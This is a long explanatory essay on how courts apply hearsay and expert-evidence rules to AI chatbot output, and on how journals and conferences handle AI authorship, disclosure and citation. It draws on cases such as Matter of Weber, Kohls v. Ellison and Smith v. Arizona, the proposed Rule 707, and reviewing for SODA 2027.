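A statement in a learned treatise is admissible if the court accepts the work as a reliable authority and an expert witness either relies on the statement or is asked about it in cross-examination. Saltzburg points out that two respected treatises can contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. Courts admit treatises anyway because experts cannot do without other people's work. That reason applies when an engineer uses ChatGPT to find a passage in a handbook and then cites the handbook. It is a much weaker reason to admit ChatGPT's own analysis of an accident, which no other engineers have read and criticised. ChatGPT's record on similar questions gives some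 indication of how good the analysis is, as an author's earlier books do for a new one.

Reasons for trusting documents can also weaken when writing becomes easier. Courts used to admit statements in any authentic document at least twenty years old, partly because few people plan a fraud that far ahead. Saltzburg warned that stored emails and texts would eventually supply millions of old documents written in a hurry, and the exception now covers only documents from before 1998. Similarly, a long, polished report used to be a sign of effort, but Autenrieth had a draft of his in seventeen minutes.

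Some statements are credible because the speaker had something to lose by making them. If a technician admitted before he died that he had never tested the sensors, jurors may hear the admission, because people seldom say things that could lose them money or their liberty unless they are true. Saltzburg cites a court that would not apply this exception to a prisoner's statement that he had murdered a guard, because the prisoner was already serving three life sentences. ChatGPT has even less to lose, so its apology for an error is weak evidence that it made one. An engineer's admission that she got a claim from ChatGPT is more credible. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that people will trust her somewhat less for it, so she has little reason to make it unless it is true.

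The *residual exception* lets a judge admit hearsay that fits none of the other categories. The judge must find that the statement has enough guarantees of trustworthiness and is better evidence on the point than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. This reasoning suits AI answers best, because it depends on the particular statement rather than the type of document. A good record on flammability limits would count in ChatGPT's favour, but its figure for propylene would still fail the second requirement, because the supplier's data sheet is better evidence and the engineer could find it in a minute. A pattern that an AI system found in ten million sensor readings might meet both requirements if the system had a good record and no person could read them all.

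### Hearsay within hearsay

A service log might read, "Serviced sensor 4. Customer says it was rewired in May." Under Rule 805, each layer of hearsay needs its own exception. The log may qualify as a business record because the technician had a duty to keep it, but the customer had no such duty. The log could therefore prove that the technician serviced the sensor, but not that anyone had rewired it.

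A reader could treat an engineer's report in the same way if it includes ChatGPT's summary of posts on an online forum. Her record of careful work is a reason to trust what she observed herself, but it gives little reason to trust ChatGPT's summary unless she checked it. Even if the summary is accurate, the posts could be false. If she presents the summary as her own, the reader doesn't see that the claims came from forum posts or that ChatGPT summarized them.

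### Adopting someone else's words

In a lawsuit, each side can use the other's statements against it. These include *adopted statements*, someone else's words that a party has endorsed. Suppose a contractor emails a customer ChatGPT's explanation of why a sensor failed and adds, "This is exactly right." If the customer later sues him, she can use the explanation against him as if he had written it. If he had forwarded the explanation without comment, she would find it harder to argue that he had adopted it.

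Saltzburg quotes the drafters of this rule, who wrote of a party's statements that "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required", because parties in an adversary system are responsible for what they and their agents say. This reason extends to AI text more easily than any of the others, because the contractor has to answer for the explanation regardless of whether ChatGPT has beliefs or how often it is right.

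But an adopted statement can be used as evidence only against the person who adopted it. The contractor cannot use his own endorsement as evidence that the explanation is correct. Similarly, when an expert signs a ChatGPT draft, others can hold him to it, but his signature gives them little reason to believe it. The legal rule itself would not normally apply to Autenrieth, who was a witness and not a party.

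### Critics of the rule

Some scholars would abolish the hearsay rule. Sevier names Ronald Allen and Paul Milich among them, and lists Richard Posner, Roger Park, Eleanor Swift and Richard Friedman among those who have proposed reforms. Other countries have abandoned the rule, at least in part. Critics can point out that courts routinely trust jurors to weigh testimony from biased character witnesses and from experts who contradict each other.

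One hearsay exception admits statements that people make in the excitement of an event, on the theory that they have had no time to invent anything. In an opinion that Saltzburg quotes, a federal appeals judge doubts this, citing studies in which people needed less than a second to make up a lie. Saltzburg defends the exception because a party has to show what the startling event was and how it affected the speaker, and jurors can use that information to judge the statement. An expert could provide similar background for an AI answer, such as the prompt, the documents they uploaded, and the name of the model.

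Sevier would keep a narrower hearsay rule because he thinks the public might not accept verdicts that rest heavily on hearsay. He would exclude only statements that intentionally accuse a litigant of wrongdoing. In his pilot study of 124 people, a murder trial seemed less fair when someone relayed an absent man's accusation than when that man testified. It seemed no less fair when a phone company's report placed the defendant's phone near the scene. Sevier suggests this may be because the report accused nobody. But the report also came from a tracking system, and a company representative was there to explain its limits, and either could have made it more acceptable.

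His proposal would do little about the report in the Houston case, because a statement that 3M was 0 percent at fault clears a litigant instead of accusing one. But the survivors had as much reason as an accused person to want someone to answer for that statement.

The federal ban is shrinking slightly. If a witness's testimony contradicted something she had said earlier, jurors could generally treat the earlier statement as evidence of the facts only if she had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. An amendment in the Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, effective 1 December 2026, removes that requirement, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains. If an engineer told a colleague by email that she hadn't checked a figure, and then testified that she had, the email could help prove under the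 amendment that she hadn't. This seems right on either rationale, since she is in court to explain the contradiction.

### Hearers without a judge

Jurors may never learn that an excluded statement existed, but nobody outside court can exclude a claim. By the time the plant manager wonders where the 2 percent came from, he has already heard it and may have used it to set the alarm, so he can only give it less weight. He also has no opposing lawyer to look for weaknesses in it and no power to demand the engineer's chat logs.

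Unlike a modern juror, the manager can investigate, for example by phoning the supplier, much as a medieval juror might have questioned a neighbour. Sevier explains that medieval jurors made their own enquiries in the community, and that courts began to control what jurors heard once they had become passive listeners. A patient reading a medical report, or a member of the public reading a government review, is usually closer to the modern juror and depends more on someone else to have checked the claims.

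Refusing all second-hand claims wouldn't help either. The early hearsay rule excluded even statements by people who had since died, and courts lost so much useful evidence that they began making exceptions. Experts could hardly work under such a ban. But the manager can refuse to use a figure until the engineer says where it came from. This gives the engineer a reason to find the data sheet, much as the hearsay rule gives a lawyer a reason to bring the technician to court.

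## How courts treat machine output and experts who pass it on

Because the hearsay rule covers only statements by people, a hearsay objection will usually fail if a foreman testifies that, according to ChatGPT, a gas sensor wasn't connected. Judges can apply other rules to machine output, but the strictest apply when an expert presents it, and they only help if someone knows a machine was involved.

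### A tack on a map

The law professor Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article, begins with Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003 for re-entering the United States after deportation. He said he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions. An officer testified that she had taken their position from a GPS device and typed the coordinates into Google Earth, which put a labelled digital tack on the US side of the border. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the tack would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it. But a program had placed it, so the court treated it like a physical object. (A Delaware court had taken the other view in 2008 and excluded MapQuest's driving estimates as hearsay.)

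A party that offers a physical object has to *authenticate* it, that is, show that it is what the party says it is. This is a weak safeguard against error, since a printout of ChatGPT's answer is authentic if ChatGPT gave that answer. Under one authentication rule, the party does have to show that a system "produces an accurate result". But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the federal rules, notes that this threshold is significantly lower than the one for expert evidence.

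Roth calls the ways a machine can mislead jurors *black box dangers*: falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error. A breath-alcohol machine would be false by design if its software made it read high, whether a programmer wrote the software that way or it learned to do so from data. The machine would be inarticulate if an officer could easily misread what its number meant. It would make an analytical error if a worn sensor or a wrong setting caused it to mismeasure the alcohol in a driver's breath.

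Some courts and scholars treat the programmer as the real speaker behind a machine's output. Roth thinks this is only partly right, because programmers and operators influence the output but are not its only source. Jurors may therefore learn little from hearing one of them testify. An expert who reads out a machine's result may even do harm, since her presence can create what Roth calls a "veneer of scrutiny" even though nobody has examined the machine.

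Roth would give jurors the means to judge risky machine output rather than impose a general ban on it. Courts turned to machines largely because people are unreliable, and the hearsay rule depends on oaths and cross-examination, which don't suit a machine. Under her proposals, developers would test software before anyone used it in a case, and people with competing views would have a say in its assumptions. Before trial, the other side could obtain the program's earlier outputs and run it with different inputs, much as lawyers put hypothetical questions to experts. Judges would require evidence that a machine doing an expert's job is reliable. They might also warn jurors about its weaknesses or require corroboration.

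Running the program again would be a good test of a report like the one in the Watson Grinding case. The plaintiffs' lawyers could give ChatGPT the same documents and ask it to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If it wrote an equally confident report, the jurors would know how little either report proved. Roth would also let litigants see a program's source code where they need it, but this would help much less with a chatbot, because its code does not show why it gave a particular answer.

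Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead change the definition of hearsay to include AI statements. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he warns that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under his definition, a judge would exclude that testimony unless an exception applied.

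The Advisory Committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because it addresses unreliable statements through cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is not a strong objection to Bellin's proposal, since nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and courts exclude what she said unless there is some other reason to admit it. A bigger difficulty is that the hearsay exceptions fit AI answers unevenly. For most answers, judges would probably have to use the residual exception and ask whether the particular answer was trustworthy, which is close to what they already ask about experts.

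### Reliable methods and borrowed facts

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, her testimony will help the jurors, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* standard, after a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone had tested a method and how often it went wrong. New York's courts use the older *Frye* standard, which requires that experts in the field generally accept the method.

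An engineer cannot avoid Rule 702 by letting ChatGPT do the analysis. According to the Advisory Committee, the rule applies to any AI system that a testifying expert uses to reach her conclusion. If ChatGPT has been accurate on known flammability limits, a judge might accept its figure for propylene, but not its conclusion about who caused an explosion.

Rule 703 is more permissive. An expert may rely on inadmissible material if experts in her field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. A doctor can base an opinion on a nurse's notes and a radiologist's report without either of them testifying. The party calling the expert may show jurors the inadmissible material only if its value in helping them assess her opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. An engineer who wants to rely on a chatbot under this rule needs to show more than that many engineers do the same, because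 the reliance has to be reasonable and a common practice can still be careless.

Courts also try to stop experts from simply relaying other people's opinions. In *Dura Automotive Systems v. CTS* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a hydrogeologist whose opinion depended on computer models of groundwater. Colleagues at his firm had run the models, and he was not an expert in them. The court accepted that experts use assistants, who normally don't have to testify, but it would not let him present other people's professional judgement on questions he could not assess himself.

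This reasoning applies equally to an engineer who signs a chatbot's analysis that she cannot assess, whether or not chatbots can assert things. An engineer who had worked through the analysis and could defend its assumptions would be in a much better position, even if ChatGPT had written all of it.

### An absent analyst

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court considered an expert who had passed on the findings of a person rather than a machine. Police had found Jason Smith with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a state laboratory, tested samples and identified methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis, but she left the laboratory before the trial. Prosecutors instead called Greggory Longoni, a forensic scientist who had taken no part in the testing. He told the jurors what was in her notes and report, then gave what he described as his independent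 opinion, which matched hers.

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Arizona's courts found no violation, reasoning that Smith could cross-examine Longoni and that the prosecutors had used Rast's statements only to explain the basis of his opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed. Longoni had never tested the samples, so his opinion had no basis unless Rast had done the work she recorded. Her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecutors had offered them for their truth.

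The Court did not decide whether Smith's rights had been violated. The right to confrontation covers only *testimonial* statements, roughly those that people make mainly as evidence for a prosecution. The Court sent the case back to Arizona to decide whether Rast's statements were testimonial.

The ruling's logic also fits an engineer who adopts ChatGPT's analysis of an accident. She may call the analysis merely the basis of her opinion, but it supports her opinion only if it is correct. But the ruling does not apply to her. Only defendants in criminal trials have the right to confront witnesses, so nobody could invoke it in a civil suit like the one against 3M. Courts have also generally held that a machine's raw output is not a witness's statement. A prosecutor can therefore often call a new expert to interpret an instrument's graphs, but risks violating the right if that expert repeats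 what an absent analyst wrote about preparing the samples.

Roth argues that a machine can be a witness under the Sixth Amendment. She would interpret the right to confrontation as a right to challenge evidence meaningfully, which a defendant could do with test results or access to the software.

*Smith* also left unclear whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report without mentioning it to the jury. The Advisory Committee found that lower courts disagree and that most seem to forbid it. The Committee postponed any change to Rule 703 because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question soon. If most of the lower courts are right, the Constitution could bar an expert in a criminal trial from relying on a colleague's testimonial report, while only the ordinary rules of evidence would limit her reliance on an AI system's analysis of the same data.

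### Experts who used AI

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), the expert Charles Ranson estimated what a New York trust would have earned if the trustee had sold a property in the Bahamas and invested the money. He had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculations but could not recall his prompts. The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in a particular fund would have grown to, and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

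Copilot's three answers differed by about 0.3 percent, which would hardly matter to an estimate of damages, but a calculator would have given the same answer each time. The judge had no evidence that Copilot was reliable, and he found faults in Ranson's estimate that were unrelated to AI. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. The decision came from a trial court, so it does not bind other New York judges.

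In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a Minnesota case, Jeff Hancock's declaration cited papers that do not exist. Because the false citations had destroyed her trust in the declaration, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded it and refused to let the attorney general file a corrected version. She did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research, and she accepted that he was an expert on the subject.

An expert's declaration is useful to a judge mainly because she doesn't have to redo his research. Once she learned that nobody had checked the citations, she would have had to check the rest of the declaration herself or take it on faith, even if everything else in it was true, as Hancock maintained.

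The judge in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025) was more relaxed about an expert who, after finishing his report, asked ChatGPT how to attach a hammer head. She could see that his opinion rested on decades of experience in joining different materials, so ChatGPT had little chance to distort it. The ruling seems right, but ChatGPT's agreement adds little to the testimony, because an expert who consults a chatbot after reaching his opinion can leave out any answer that disagrees with it.

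In 2026 another judge treated the prompts an expert's team had used to select documents as part of the basis for her opinions. This ruling could matter more in practice than the others. Federal procedure requires many experts to disclose the facts and data they considered but protects drafts of their reports. An expert who wanted to hide a chat log might therefore call it a draft. That would be difficult if the prompts had determined which evidence she saw, but she could still try it if she had only asked for better wording.

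These judges mostly wanted to know whether the expert had independent grounds for the conclusion and could show how the work was done. None of them needed to decide whether the conclusion was true. The test is sensible, but a judge can apply it to AI use only after someone discovers that use, so we can learn little from these rulings about how courts handle experts whose AI use goes undiscovered.

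### Proposed Rule 707

A party can avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert. The Advisory Committee gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A party might also submit the output directly, with a certificate of authenticity.

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this loophole. The first version applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same evidence from a person would have been expert testimony. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the committee voted eight to one in 2025 to seek public comment, without presuming that the rule should be enacted.

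Many of the comments opposed the proposal. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

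The department has a point, because another rule bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge. But the person who ran the machine can say he is only reporting what the screen showed, not giving an opinion. Rule 702 covers witnesses who qualify as experts, and he doesn't claim to be one.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised a different objection, that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Parties might see a rule on presenting AI output without an expert as a way to save the expert's fee. But they can already try to present AI output that way without meeting any of the four requirements.

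Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" too broad, and others feared many side disputes about admissibility, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one critic complained that judges would have to translate the vocabulary of human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms", and wanted the committee to write separate standards for machines. But the same AI output would then have to meet different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

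The committee's 2026 redraft keeps the four requirements and covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that people have set. This definition still seems to include a satnav predicting an arrival time. A party would have to give the other side notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

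A note attached to the draft suggests that judges consider whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the other side had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output. The party offering it could overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This approach is reasonable for chatbots because people can measure their accuracy on many kinds of question, even though nobody can fully explain their answers.

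The redraft would not guarantee that jurors hear from a witness who could be questioned about the output. As the committee acknowledges, a party could use an expert to persuade the judge before the trial and then show the jurors only the output. The other side could bring its own expert or point to contradictory outputs, and the judge could warn the jurors that machines make mistakes. The redraft also would not have applied to the Watson Grinding report, because an expert presented it.

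On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. The redraft would have needed a new round of public comment, and the members wanted to hear from technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes. The committee has drafted a separate rule for these, about whether a recording or document is genuine. A policy counsel at OpenAI told the members that she did not think there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. The meeting has not produced a Rule 707 that courts can apply. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project,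 amid concerns about the burden on litigators, slow rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

Ontario is going ahead with rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a committee there has drafted some and expected to have the text in November.

### What still escapes testing

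Without Rule 707, how closely a US federal court examines a second-hand claim depends on both where it came from and who presents it.

| Source of the claim | Who or what presents it | Main check | What may go untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absent analyst** | Another expert, in a criminal trial | *Smith v. Arizona* | Statements that are not testimonial |
| **AI system, openly** | Expert | Rules 702 and 703 | Little, if the judge applies them strictly |
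| **AI system, without attribution** | Expert | Rules 702 and 703 | The AI system's reliability |
| **AI system, openly** | Ordinary witness | Authentication | The AI system's reliability |
| **AI system, without attribution** | Company record | Business records exception | The AI system's reliability and its very involvement |

Ordinary witnesses have the clearest way around Rule 702, and Rule 707 would have closed it. But when a foreman testifies that he got a claim from ChatGPT, everyone in the courtroom knows where it came from. The other side's lawyer can ask what he typed, and can show the jurors that rewording the question changes ChatGPT's answer.

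An expert who relays an AI system's claim as her own is subject to the strictest rules but may still avoid them. A judge who believes she did the analysis will ask about her qualifications and methods, and she may answer well, but nobody will ask about ChatGPT's error rate. Changing the standards for AI evidence would not help unless experts also had to disclose what they had used.

An AI system's role can be even harder to detect in company records. Suppose a technician asks ChatGPT why a detector keeps failing and types the answer into the service log as his own diagnosis. The business records exception covers opinions and diagnoses as well as events, so the log may be admissible years later without his testimony. The other side could object that he prepared the entry in an untrustworthy way, but only if it found out that he had used ChatGPT. An expert might rely on the log under Rule 703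 without knowing where the diagnosis came from.

An AI system's summary can also contain people's hearsay statements without identifying them as such, and the other side's lawyer would need the original statements to find out what the system had added or distorted.

In all these cases the other side can question the expert under oath about whether anyone used AI, and for which claims. The question is easy to ask, but some experts would sincerely give the wrong answer, like the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment who mistook an AI system's ideas for their own.

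## Rules for disclosing and citing AI in research

Journals ask authors before publication whether they used AI, because readers usually can't question them about it the way a lawyer can question an expert under oath. Journals also generally refuse to list an AI system as an author. They base this on rules that medical editors wrote for people, partly because doctors were putting their names on papers they had not written.

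### Why an AI system cannot be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The people who submit a paper are therefore responsible for whatever AI contributed to it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, had already taken this position. COPE (2023) adds that an AI system is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

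Journals agree more on authorship and disclosure than on other questions about AI. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found 97 journals whose guidelines mentioned AI. All 97 barred it from authorship, and 96 required authors to disclose its use. But 37 allowed AI-generated images, 39 banned them, and the rest did not state a policy.

The ban on AI authorship exists because AI systems can't take responsibility for a paper, and that would be true even of a system that never made a mistake. ICMJE warns that AI output can be incorrect or biased, but gives this as a reason for authors to check it. Journals do list authors who died before publication and can't answer questions, but unlike an AI system, those authors accepted responsibility while they were alive, and their colleagues can usually say what they did.

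### Guests and ghosts

Drug companies have had papers written by *ghost authors*, who are not named, and published under the names of *guest authors*, who did not do the work. In 2009, *PLOS Medicine* and the *New York Times* persuaded a US court to release documents about Wyeth, which sold hormone treatments for the menopause. The documents showed that a writing firm paid by Wyeth had drafted articles favourable to the treatments and recruited doctors to sign them.

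Even when every sentence in such an article was true, readers were wrong about who had chosen the evidence, and they judged the article by the doctor's reputation instead of the company's. An expert who signs a chatbot's analysis lends it her reputation in the same way.

ICMJE's criteria for authorship have long required a substantial contribution to the research, a part in writing or revising the paper, and approval of the final version. In 2013, after some authors had denied responsibility for parts of suspect papers that they had not done themselves, the committee added that each author must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. A chatbot can arguably meet some of the older criteria, but not this one. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* still lists ghost and guest authorship among the practices authors must avoid.

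Unlike Wyeth's ghostwriters, ChatGPT has no product to sell, though a slanted prompt can do much the same damage. An editor who discovers that ChatGPT drafted a paper can only have the authors disclose it. If the ghostwriter is human, the editor can add her to the list of authors if she qualifies, or name her in the acknowledgements, and readers can then ask her what she did.

### Disclosing, citing and tracing

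Suppose the engineer publishes a paper on gas alarms and takes the flammability limit of propylene from ChatGPT. She could acknowledge this in three ways, some of which would help her readers much more than others.

| What she does | What she writes | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Discloses use** | "I used ChatGPT in preparing this paper." | Read the whole paper more warily |
| **Cites the chatbot** | "The limit is about 2 percent (ChatGPT, 3 May 2026)." | See which claim came from ChatGPT |
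| **Traces the claim** | "The limit is about 2 percent (supplier's safety data sheet)." | Look the figure up |

Citing ChatGPT is honest, but it gives the figure little support. A reader who asks ChatGPT the same question may get a different answer, and OpenAI may have replaced the model since. The engineer could publish a transcript, but that would only show what ChatGPT wrote, not whether it was right. Scholars sometimes cite private conversations with colleagues, which readers can't retrieve, but a reader can write to the colleague, who owes him an explanation and may be embarrassed if she has none.

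ICMJE tells authors not to reference AI-generated material as a primary source and, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, not to cite AI as an author. The primary-source rule needs an exception for research on chatbots, since a study of how often ChatGPT gets flammability limits right has to quote its answers as data. When AI generates research results, the Philippine surgical journal PJOHNS asks for the full prompt, the time and date, and the version of the tool in its policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. With these details, other researchers could repeat the query, though the answer might change.

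General style guides, which students and journalists also use, are more permissive. The American Psychological Association's guide credits the company that made the model as the author of its output. The Modern Language Association tells writers not to treat the tool as an author and to check any sources it names. *The Chicago Manual of Style* generally puts a chatbot conversation in a note and leaves it out of the bibliography. Readers can learn from these citations where a sentence came from, but a correctly formatted citation does not make ChatGPT a good authority on the subject.

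USACH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a policy for journals at the University of Santiago in Chile, requires authors to find and cite sources that support a chatbot's claims. They must also look for opposing views, because chatbots may leave these out. The second requirement is more valuable because an author who searches only for support will often find some, even for a claim that most of the literature rejects.

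If the engineer traces one figure from ChatGPT to the data sheet, her readers hardly need to know that she used ChatGPT. They do need to know if ChatGPT chose the studies she discusses, because checking those studies won't reveal which ones it left out. A new argument that ChatGPT produced has no original source to cite, so she has to be able to defend it herself.

### Two publishers' rules

*Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) explained the journal's latest changes on 2 December. PLOS's general policy asks authors to name each tool, describe how they used it and evaluated its output, and state which parts of the work it affected. This information goes in a dedicated part of the Methods section, or in the Acknowledgements if the article has no Methods. Readers therefore learn which parts came from AI and what the authors did to check them,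 which is more than a bare disclosure provides.

Manusights' *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, reports that authors who use AI in figures must disclose it in the legends. They need not disclose AI help with spelling, grammar or clearer phrasing. PLOS recommends disclosing AI translation but does not require it.

Oxford University Press announced new guidelines for books and journal articles in September. Under these guidelines, Heaton reports, authors should be open about "any significant use" of AI and verify what it generates. PLOS exempts particular kinds of help, whereas Oxford's test depends on how much the help mattered. Oxford's test is closer to what readers care about but harder for authors to apply.

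The PLOS and Oxford policies could both miss a small change with a large effect, such as ChatGPT changing "may have caused" to "caused" while tidying a sentence. PLOS exempts help with phrasing, and an author may not think a two-word change is significant enough to disclose under Oxford's policy.

PLOS also requires that a paper's hypotheses, interpretations and conclusions be the authors' own ideas, even if a language model contributed to the text. Read strictly, this bars a scientist from publishing a hypothesis that Claude suggested, even if she fully discloses its source. A more generous reading would let her adopt the hypothesis once she understood it and had her own reasons to test it. The generous reading seems better, since scientists have always taken up suggestions from other people. Mathematicians now face a harder case, in which an AI system may supply the entire argument.

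### Reviewing for SODA 2027

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) recounts that the conference received about 50 percent more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI.

Those two figures are consistent. If submissions had been at the expected level, his share would have been 28 papers instead of 42, so he had about 14 extra. Poor AI-heavy papers could account for most of that increase, as he suspects, but his pile was small, and some of those papers might have arrived in any year.

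He could reject half of the 12 without sending them to other reviewers. The rest were harder to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished first few pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA guarantees only that reviewers will read the abstract, the references and the first ten pages. That limit was reasonable when polished writing was still a sign of effort.

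Another paper was written entirely by a language model, and the people who submitted it admitted in their reply to the referees that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past human referees, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train the model. Referees normally do this work unpaid, on the assumption that the authors believe in the paper and will stand behind it, but in this case nobody did.

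SODA had required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He wants journals and conferences to urgently require detailed disclosures, and researchers to treat writing them as a serious part of their work. His own essay opens with such a disclosure. He states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, search for legal precedents, find words he could define but not recall, and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote the text himself.

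A detailed rule would have made the unread paper's authors easier to discipline, though it would not have made them honest. If a form asks which authors have checked each proof, authors who have read nothing must either admit it or write something false. Under a vague rule, they can say that they "used AI tools" and leave a reviewer to guess the rest.

### Who signs a proof

Mathematicians also disagree about who to name as the author of a proof that an AI system found. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

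Mathematics has precedents for crediting a computer or a group as an author. Doron Zeilberger has for decades credited his computer as an author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, and large online collaborations have published under the name D. H. J. Polymath. Neither practice caused much trouble, because readers knew that Zeilberger took responsibility for Ekhad's work, and Polymath's members had worked out the proofs in public.

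COPE's reasons count against Anthropic's practice more than against OpenAI's, because OpenAI, unlike Claude, is a legal entity and so can hold copyright, declare a conflict of interest and withdraw a paper. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement for its journals (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*), so they could not accept a paper that named Claude as its author. Some journals would reject both practices. *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* (岳, 2026), a survey of new rules in China, reports that a journal of vocational education accepts as authors only natural persons who can bear responsibility for what they publish.

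A company can sign a paper that nobody there understands. A reader who doubts the fourth step of a proof signed by OpenAI needs someone at the company who understands that step. If nobody does, OpenAI may be legally responsible for the paper but can only put the question back to its model.

Reserving credit for humans can also mislead. If a mathematician gives a model a conjecture and gets back a complete proof, a paper with only her name on it suggests that she found the proof. Unless the paper says what the model did, this would effectively be guest authorship.

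The dispute is hard to settle because readers use a list of authors to learn both who did the work and who is responsible for it. When people did all the work, these were mostly the same people. A paper could instead state that Claude found the proof and that a named mathematician has checked it and will answer questions, so that readers know both things regardless of whose name comes first.

### What a proof checker settles

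Proofs are also the claims that readers can check most fully without trusting the author. In a system such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Anyone can rerun the check. The reader has to trust the checking program, but it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or a chatbot wrote the proof. Such a check would have immediately exposed the empty proofs in the SODA paper.

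The program checks the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem the reader has in mind. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction can be correct and still mislead someone who reads the minus sign in the ordinary way. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. This is usually much quicker than checking the proof, but no program can guarantee that the statement matches the claim.

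A valid proof does not show whether the result matters. If thousands of correct theorems arrive each week, a conference still needs people to decide which are new and worth reading. An author who submits a theorem is also telling referees that it deserves their time, and those who submitted the unread SODA paper had no basis for saying so.

In January 2026, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested that contributors to a Lean project on the prime number theorem disclose which proofs AI had helped to generate and which tools they had used, even though the proofs were subject to machine checking (Tao, 2026, *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*). One reason he gave was that labels would help anyone who later used the code to train AI models. He also worried that contributors would easily forget to add the labels.

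A model may also reproduce the central idea of an earlier mathematician's paper without crediting it, and Lean will still accept the proof. ICMJE makes human authors responsible for finding and citing such sources because AI tools might not.

Researchers in some disciplines would want a person behind the argument even if a machine could guarantee that it was correct. The new AI policy of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* describes philosophy as a discipline that people conduct for one another, and one that aims at the cultivation of understanding "rather than merely the generation of truths" (BJPS 2026). Many mathematicians feel the same about proofs. A checked proof of a million steps may establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why.

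### Boilerplate

Critics of disclosure rules say that authors will simply paste in a standard sentence, as happened with 95 papers at one machine learning conference. Some journals supply the sentences. Lublin University of Technology's *Sample declarations* includes one for authors who used AI only to correct their language. It already states that they reviewed every change and take full responsibility, so they only have to insert the tool's name.

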